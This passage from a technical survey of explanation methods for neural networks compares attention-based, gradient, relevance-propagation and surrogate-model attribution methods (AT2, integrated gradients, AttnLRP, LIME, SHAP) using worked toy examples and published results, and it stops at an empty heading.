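Most of the negative results above come from reading attention weights directly, taking a weight of 0.3 to mean more influence than a weight of 0.1. Researchers can also calibrate the weights first, by measuring how each head's weights relate to the effects of removal, and then use that relationship to interpret the weights on new text.

AT2, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this with one learned coefficient per head. If aₕ(i) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of part i, averaged over the tokens of the response, then

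score(i) = θ₁·a₁(i) + θ₂·a₂(i) + … + θₙ·aₙ(i)

where n is the number of heads in the whole model and θ₁ to θₙ are the coefficients. Averaging all the heads is the special case in which every coefficient is the same. To learn better coefficients for a given model, AT2 proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 example inputs, each with the model's own response.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations, each of which hides about half of the tokens from the attention heads.
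3. Record the probability of the original response under each ablation.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as well as possible with those probabilities. (AT2 first converts the probabilities to log-odds.)

To score a new response, AT2 only has to combine the attention weights using the fixed coefficients.

The two heads from the earlier example illustrate the difference this makes. Both gave A 0.30 and B 0.15, but C received 0.05 from the first and 0.45 from the second, so averaging puts C above B:

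| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two heads | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Coefficients 1 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0.095 |
| Average effect in random ablations | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

AT2 learns from the last row. When A is present, the probability of the correct answer is 0.9. When A is absent, B is present half the time, so the average is 0.5, and A's average effect is therefore 0.4. Leave-one-out scored A and B at 0, but random ablations remove both a quarter of the time, so both show an effect. Training would lower the coefficient of the second head, which favours C. But AT2 can only reweight the information the heads provide, and both heads give A twice the weight of B, so no choice of coefficients can give the two sentences equal scores.

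Attention heads in real models differ in a similar way. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini was asked about the shortest field goal a player kicked in an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances the response mentioned, while other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with news summaries and questions about supplied documents. They also tested whether it could trace the final answers of a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to the steps of reasoning the model had written beforehand. The measures were the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score:

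- AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. Its advantage over average attention was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly.
- It performed about as well as surrogate models fitted to each example separately, which need many ablations for every new response.
- Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

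Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a response then takes less than half the time of a single run. The per-example methods need at least 32 runs per response to do as well, so AT2 uses less computation overall once there are about 2,000 responses to explain.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove the least important passages from HotpotQA questions, then had the models answer again from the remaining passages.

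This improved the answers more than choosing the passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question. The result is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on the ablation metrics. However, like Liu and colleagues' highlighting experiment, it doesn't show what influenced the original answer.

AT2 has the usual advantage of methods built on ablation on the main metrics. Its calibration is also specific to one model and one kind of removal, so a new model needs new coefficients. Inputs very unlike the training examples need a new check against ablations.

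### Choosing heads for each word

AT2 uses the same coefficients for every word, but a head that matters for "sheep" may not matter for "green". Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, select heads separately for each word that a vision-language model writes. Ideally, they would block each head's attention to the image, one head at a time, and measure how far the word's score falls at that layer. This would take far too many runs, so they estimate the fall:

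fall ≈ [sum over blocked patches of aⱼ·(gⱼ − ḡ)] / [1 − sum over blocked patches of aⱼ]

Here aⱼ is the head's attention weight on token j, gⱼ is how much the word's score would rise per unit of extra weight on that token, and ḡ is the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. The formula subtracts ḡ because blocking a patch moves its weight to the other tokens.

If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to text, 0.3 to one patch and 0.2 to another, and g is 2 for the first patch and 0 for everything else, then ḡ is 0.6. The estimated fall from blocking the first patch is 0.3 × 1.4 / 0.7 = 0.6. The second patch has a larger weight than many patches receive, but blocking it would raise the word's score, so WISH excludes it when ranking the head.

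WISH ranks all the heads by this estimate and keeps those before the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one of LLaVA-1.5's captions, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then draws the map from the selected heads' gradients, using attention weights only to help choose the heads.

Across six vision-language models, blocking the heads that WISH selected affected the word more than blocking heads selected by five other criteria. This is a fair test of the approximation, though it again favours a method designed to predict the effect of blocking. Wahba and colleagues also report better results than existing methods in most comparisons that involved locating objects or altering parts of the image.

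Their maps for words such as "a" illustrate why plausibility is a poor guide. Some evaluations assume that such words have no visual content and penalise any map that highlights part of the image for them. But when a model wrote the "a" in "a horse", the WISH map often already highlighted the horse. Wahba and colleagues suggest that the model was using the image for the noun it had yet to write, and propose testing this by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the noun becomes less likely.

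## Gradient and relevance maps

Researchers often use gradients to check or reweight attention maps, but a gradient can also serve as a map on its own. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. If S is the score to explain, such as the model's score for one class or one token, and xᵢ is one number in the input, then

gradient for i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

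Software computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers, as it does when training a model. One backward pass gives the gradient for every number in the input, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each part.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so each token has a list of gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning this list into one score. The first measures sensitivity by adding up the absolute values of the gradients. The second, gradient times input, estimates contribution by multiplying each gradient by its input number and adding up the products. It assumes that the rate of change would stay the same if the input shrank to zero. It gives the exact contributions for the two investments described earlier because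 the formula for the capital is linear. Neural networks are not linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong for them.

### Saturation

Gradients require inputs that can change gradually, so suppose that sentences A and B of the running example can be partly present. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the probability of the correct answer be

p = 0.1 + 0.8·(a + b − ab)

This matches the original table whenever a and b are 0 or 1. The gradients are

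∂p/∂a = 0.8·(1 − b) and ∂p/∂b = 0.8·(1 − a)

When both sentences are present, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 for each sentence. This is called saturation, where the output depends on an input but no longer responds to small changes in it. When neither sentence is present, each gradient is 0.8, even though an absent sentence contributes nothing.

Explaining the raw score instead of the probability helps when saturation comes from a very confident model, but not when it comes from redundancy, because the gradient is then 0 on either scale.

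SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Its main purpose is to make maps less speckled, because gradients in deep networks can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs. In the example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and any value above 1 is cut back to 1, SmoothGrad gives A and B about 0.06 each. This is better than 0 but still far too low, because the noisy copies stay close to the original input.

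### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. If x̄ is the baseline, then

score(i) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t·(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, software averages the gradients at a number of points along the path.

If the baseline is a text with neither sentence, a and b both equal t along the path. Each gradient falls steadily from 0.8 to 0, averaging 0.4, so A and B score 0.4 each. Together they account for the whole rise in the output from 0.1 to 0.9. As Bau explains, the scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

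Other baselines give different scores for the same text and the same model:

| Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both half present | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct because they measure changes from different starting points. When the baseline includes B, A's score is its leave-one-out score.

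For images, the usual baseline is all black or all grey. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero, so the map of a photograph of a black cat could leave out most of the cat. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because someone explaining a new output usually cannot tell which baseline is best. The path from baseline to input raises the same problem as with Steerling-8B, since few models are trained on half-present words.

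### Grad-CAM

Bau also questions the fine detail of pixel maps. A dark pixel between two bright ones is probably part of the same shape, so it is hard to believe that it doesn't matter. Grad-CAM scores regions instead. Its designers built it for convolutional networks, an older kind of image model whose layers consist of many feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records where in the image one learned pattern appears.

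1. Choose a class and a layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives map k a single weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid over the image.

For example, suppose a layer has two feature maps with two cells each. One responds to fur, with values of 3 on the left and 0 on the right, and the other responds to grass, with values of 1 and 4. If their weights for the class "dog" are 0.5 and −0.1, the left cell scores 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The right cell scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which the method sets to 0, so the map highlights only the left cell and doesn't show that the grass counted against "dog".

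According to Bau, Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification, and the main argument for averaging the gradients is that it works well in practice.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this for each layer until it reaches the input. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, R. The total should stay the same throughout:

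sum of R in the input = sum of R in layer 1 = … = sum of R in the last layer = S

This is the conservation rule. It doesn't determine how to divide the relevance, so each type of layer also needs its own rule. If unit j computes zⱼ by adding up inputs xᵢ multiplied by learned numbers wᵢⱼ, the basic rule divides its relevance in proportion to what each input added:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ

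(In practice, a tiny number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If two inputs add 2 and 3 to a unit that has a relevance of 10, they receive relevance of 4 and 6. Any constant that the layer adds also receives a share, so the token scores alone may not add up to S.

In the running example, the constant takes 0.1 of the output of 0.9. The terms 0.8a and 0.8b receive 0.8 each, and the term −0.8ab receives −0.8. If the rule for products splits relevance equally, A and B each end up with 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the same as with integrated gradients. But the same function can also be written as

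p = 0.9 − 0.8·(1 − a)·(1 − b)

In this form, the product is 0 when both sentences are present, so LRP assigns the entire 0.9 to the constant and nothing to A or B. LRP can therefore give different scores for two models that always produce the same output. The gradient and integrated gradients always give such models the same scores, because they depend only on how the output varies with the input.

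### The randomisation tests of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps like these depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

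The tests included guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The first test gave these results:

| Map | Effect of randomising the parameters |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
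| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

(Bau's summary of the paper applies the criticism to gradient-based maps in general, but the plain gradient passed.)

If a map stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned, it can't show what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird can remain visible even when the gradients are random. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by eye.

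Passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful, since purely random scores would pass too. Later work also found several reasons why a reasonable map might fail:

- **Signs.** When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps for integrated gradients fell to about zero almost immediately. It stayed much higher when they ignored the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero once the last layer was random.
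- **The task.** Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. They trained a network on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. They relied on example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on training.
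- **Noise.** Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on one of the similarity measures. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as the plain gradient.
- **What remains intact.** Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers as they were. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after.

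Binder and colleagues also covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, in order of the scores each map gave them. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was therefore better than those three at finding the parts of the image that influence the output, although it had failed the randomisation test, where it did worse than all three. But a map could do well on the covering test without reflecting the particular model, because covering the outline of the main object would probably affect any competent classifier.

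Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test in two ways. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The averaging reduced the largest difference between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the original test as a measure of fidelity. The original test is probably most useful for ruling out maps that ignore the model, and much less useful for ranking the rest.

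### Passing relevance through attention

The basic LRP rule doesn't cover every operation in a transformer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributes unreliable gradient explanations to attention heads and normalisation layers, and proposes a version of LRP now known as CP-LRP. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all of a head's relevance goes to the values. The scores therefore show what the head gathered from each position but assign no relevance to whatever made it attend there.

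Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also pass relevance back through the attention weights:

1. A head multiplies attention weights by values, so half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values.
2. The relevance of the weights goes back through softmax to the scores. If token i has score xᵢ, attention weight sᵢ and relevance rᵢ, its score receives xᵢ·(rᵢ − sᵢ·Σr), where Σr is the total relevance of the weights.
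3. Each score is a product of a query and a key, which again receive half each.

The second step doesn't conserve relevance. In the earlier example of a head, the start marker, A, B and C had scores of 2.3, 1.8, 1.1 and 0, and weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the relevance of the weights is 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the score of A receives 1.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.54 and that of the start marker receives −0.92. The total falls from 1 to about −0.2. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero, so it behaves as if it contained a constant that absorbs the missing relevance. Oddly, though, adding 1 to all four scores would raise the relevance of A's score from 0.54 to 0.84 without changing the weights or the output.

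Conservation can also fail at the positional encoding, which carries information about where each token is. *Revisiting LRP* notes that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore it.

AttnLRP needs only about as much computation as one backward pass. Arras and colleagues proved that it can be computed as gradient times input, with small changes to a few layers. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to score the inputs of forecasting models.

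Arras and colleagues compared the methods on sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The correct choice depends on the subject, so a good map should highlight it. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose correctly. LRP here treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does.

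| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

On Llama, the plain gradient was barely better than random scores. AttnLRP did very well on Llama but worse than LRP on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods rank differently on the two models. The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb used the subject to pick it. This is likely for most sentences, but other words can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural.

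### Where relevance diverges from leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, identify two likely causes of the disagreement between AttnLRP and leave-one-out.

When a relevance method splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, the scores can depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. Take y = x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24. A network that computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃ gives the inputs relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes x₁·(x₂·x₃) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so leave-one-out gives all three the same score in both networks.

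To test this on real images, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without softmax that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same parameters and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still disagree with leave-one-out. In a standard transformer, softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the result applies more directly to linear attention.

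The second suspected cause is the softmax rule. It relies on the gradient at the current scores, which can be nearly useless for predicting the effect of removing a token. A test by You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which bypasses softmax, on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The removal score in the table, where higher is better, is the model's average output as words are removed from least to most relevant, minus the average for the reverse order.

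| Method | Short reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Short reviews: removal score | Long reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Long reviews: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

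Bypassing softmax more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones. Most of the gain on short reviews came from the middle and later layers. You et al. present CP-LRP as a way to locate the error and explicitly say they don't propose a remedy.

Errors in LRP also probably don't explain all of the disagreement with leave-one-out. On long reviews, leave-one-out had less than half the removal score of either version of LRP. Long reviews usually express the same opinion several times, and leave-one-out misses redundant evidence. On short reviews, AttnLRP agreed less with leave-one-out than CP-LRP did but had a slightly better removal score. The first objection to AttnLRP is stronger, because two networks that compute the same function respond identically to every removal, so each input should receive the same score in both.

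### GLIMPSE: one map for a whole answer

Most of these methods explain one score at a time, but a vision-language model may answer in several sentences. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combines attention and gradients into one map of the image for a whole answer:

1. For each token of the answer, multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the token's score with respect to that weight, and set negative products to zero. This keeps only attention that supported the token.
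2. Combine the heads in each layer, giving more weight to those whose attention falls where the gradients are positive.
3. Carry the results through the layers, as rollout does, but by adding instead of multiplying. Layers with larger gradients count for more, and so do later layers.
4. Average the maps of all the answer's tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

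This takes one backward pass per token of the answer. Shen tested the maps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways.

The first test measures the maps' plausibility by comparing them with records of which parts of a picture people attended to when answering the same questions. One measure is the rank correlation between the model's map and the human map. The other is how far the model's map is above its own average, in standard deviations, in the 5% of places where human attention was highest.

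The second test measures faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves for the highest-scoring 30% of image patches. Insertion starts from a blurred picture. The table gives the average height of each curve, on a scale where 0 is the blurred picture and 1 is the original.

| Map | Rank correlation with people | Height at people's top 5% | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
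|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Earlier attention–gradient method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE beat the other automatic methods on both tests. But the human maps did even better on deletion and insertion, although they contain no information about the model. The deletion and insertion curves therefore partly measure whether a map finds the evidence anyone would need to answer the question. A map can score well on them without revealing anything specific to the model, a weakness shared by the covering test for image classifiers.

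The agreement with people also comes partly from tuning. Shen reports the settings that performed best, and the tests of individual design choices measure only agreement with people. Without the preference for later layers, the height at people's top 5% fell from 1.014 to −0.210.

Disagreement with human attention isn't necessarily evidence against a map. When Shen asked the model what type of tennis court a picture showed, people had looked mostly at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered "clay" and mentioned both the surface and the lines. An earlier study used a different explanation method on the same collection of human maps, found a rank correlation of −0.20, and concluded that vision-language models focus on very different regions from people. Shen's 0.25 comes from a different model and perhaps different questions, so the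 two figures are not directly comparable, but at least some of the difference may come from the explanation method.

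## Local surrogate models: LIME, Shapley values and context attribution

Gradients and relevance scores require access to a model's internal numbers. Someone who can only run the model on altered inputs can instead fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the model near one input. The formula's coefficients serve as attribution scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants.

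### How LIME works

To explain one prediction, LIME does the following:

1. It splits the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words, or patches of similar pixels called superpixels.
2. It makes many altered versions of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. Missing words disappear and missing superpixels turn grey.
3. It runs the model on each version and records the probability of the class to explain.
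4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more than K of the parts.
6. It reports the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the part raised the probability.

In symbols, let f be the model, z an altered version, z′ the list of 1s and 0s that records which parts z contains, and g the linear formula. LIME looks for the g that minimises

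L + Ω(g), where L = sum over all z of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

L measures how badly the formula imitates the model. D is the distance between z and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The complexity penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients without LASSO.

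The first step limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of superpixels explains this, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME on product reviews, using simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so it was known which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect. This is a good test of faithfulness because it needs no human judgement about what looks sensible. But the classifiers were far simpler than a language model, and LIME was limited to ten words, the same maximum as the classifiers.

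### The husky and the wolf

For LIME's most famous demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

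They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
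| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change. However, Ribeiro and colleagues report no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have made some students look harder. The flaw was also easy to recognise once highlighted.

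A second case is more realistic because the flaw was in a standard dataset. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. If the explanation was right, the classifier should have done badly on texts without these words, and it did, scoring 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The explanation correctly predicted how the classifier would behave, which is stronger evidence than the students' reactions.

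### What the coefficients mean

The three-sentence example is small enough to run the model on all eight subsets of A, B and C. If every subset counts equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.3 + 0.4·a + 0.4·b + 0·c

where a, b and c are 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing. As in the earlier calculation with random ablations, each sentence's coefficient is its average effect, so both sentences that state the answer get credit. But the fit explains only two thirds of the variance in the model's output, and for the original text it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1.

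Now suppose that C always stays in place and that versions closer to the original text get more weight. The original has a weight of 1, the versions missing only A or only B have 0.5 each, and the version missing both has 0.1. The coefficients of A and B fall from 0.4 to 0.16.

The model and the text are the same in both cases, but the kernel changes what the coefficient measures. With equal weights, the coefficient shows how much A matters when B is as likely to be missing as present. With these weights, it shows how much A matters when the text is nearly complete and B is usually there to replace it. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 0, which is the leave-one-out score. Since there is no correct width to decide between 0.4 and 0.16 for A, a LIME score means little to someone who doesn't know the width used.

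### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose that someone adds the parts of an input one at a time, in random order, and notes how much each part raises the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]·[ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

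M is the number of parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

In the example, A raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added before B and by nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A scores 0.4. B also scores 0.4 and C scores 0, as with LIME's equal weights and with integrated gradients.

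Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular for explaining models, under the name SHAP. They consider all methods that give each part one score and add the scores up, and ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores, added to the output for an empty input, give the actual output.
- **Missingness.** A part that is not in the input scores zero.
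- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a part's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or the third, and the prediction of 1.1 above violates local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, a method called KernelSHAP. A version that keeps k of the M parts gets the weight

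π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. The weight is infinite for the complete input and the empty one, which forces the fit to be exact for both. With ten parts, a version that keeps one part or nine has 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five. LIME gives little weight to nearly empty versions because they are far from the original. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) describes this choice of weights as the main difference between the two methods.

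The table shows what each fit predicts for the example:

| Sentences present (with C) | Actual probability | LIME, equal weights | LIME, closer versions count more | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

Shapley values are exact in the first and last rows but badly wrong in the middle one. No method that adds up separate scores could get all three rows right, because stating the answer a second time adds nothing here. The theorem shows that Shapley values are the only additive scores with certain properties, but it doesn't show that additive scores describe the model well.

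Shapley values and LIME's equal weights also happen to agree here because only two sentences state the answer. If a third did, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.27 but a LIME coefficient of 0.2.

SHAP also needs to define the model's output when parts of the input are missing. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output over the values the missing parts could take, given the parts that are present. This average is hard to compute, so they usually ignore relationships between the parts or replace the missing ones with their average values. As with integrated gradients, the scores depend on what replaces the missing parts.

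### Different explanations from repeated runs

LIME generates its altered versions of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early study of this uncertainty. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured it on a model that classifies breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient's record, using 1,000 altered versions and listing the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order varied.

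The random versions are one cause, and LASSO makes things worse because it tends to pick up some irrelevant features early. Using more versions helps, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. S-LIME, the repair that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides this as it goes. Whenever LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably beat the runner-up again on a fresh sample. If not, it increases the number of versions from n to

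n′ = n·(Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the lead that the test requires and Z_p is the current lead, both in standard errors. If the test requires 1.645 and the current lead is 0.8, S-LIME needs about 4.2 times as many versions.

This cannot work when two features matter equally, so Zhou and colleagues capped the number of versions. Redundant evidence produces such ties. If LIME had to use a random sample of versions to select one sentence in the three-sentence example, it would select A in about half of its runs and B in the other half. More samples would not help, because A and B matter equally, so it would be better to report both.

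Other fixes change how LIME chooses or weights the versions. *GLIME* (2023) describes two of them. DLIME avoids random sampling by fitting the formula to data points from the same cluster as the input, and ALIME sets the weights using an autoencoder, a type of neural network. *GLIME* treats these methods, along with KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, as different ways to sample and weight the versions. A deterministic method such as DLIME gives the same explanation every time, but that explanation can still be wrong.

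Researchers still use small samples. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 altered versions per explanation for both LIME and KernelSHAP. Zhou and colleagues found the list of features changing at five times that number. The data and settings differ, so the explanations in the 2026 paper may have been more stable than Zhou and colleagues' result suggests. But an unstable method could do badly in such a comparison just because its sample was small.

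### Important features that vanish

With an unlimited sample, LIME's randomness disappears and only the effects of its design remain. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out these effects for tables of numbers in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME can't just leave a number out, so it divides each column into bins, usually four with equal numbers of data points. A feature counts as present if the altered value falls in the same bin as the original.

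For a linear model, they proved that each average coefficient is proportional to the model's gradient for that feature. This is reassuring in one way, because features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. For the model

f(x) = 10·x₁ − 10·x₂

with eight more features that it ignores, both x₁ and x₂ matter equally. With a width of 1, LIME's coefficients at the point they tested were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished, although the first did not.

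The reason is easiest to see by rewriting their formula as

coefficient = slope × (average value inside the bin − average value outside it)

where both averages give more weight to values near the original. If the bin lies in the middle of the weighted samples, the higher and lower values outside it can cancel out, so that the two averages are equal. The coefficient is then zero, however steep the slope. Since the kernel width shifts these averages, a small change in the width can make an important feature disappear.

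Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the surrogate's prediction for the original input is generally wrong, even with unlimited samples and a linear model to explain. They analysed a slightly simplified LIME, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended the theory to the default version and to many more kinds of model. Text has no bins, so the cancellation doesn't directly apply to it. The kernel width still matters for text, as the fall from 0.4 to 0.16 showed.

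### Recent assessments

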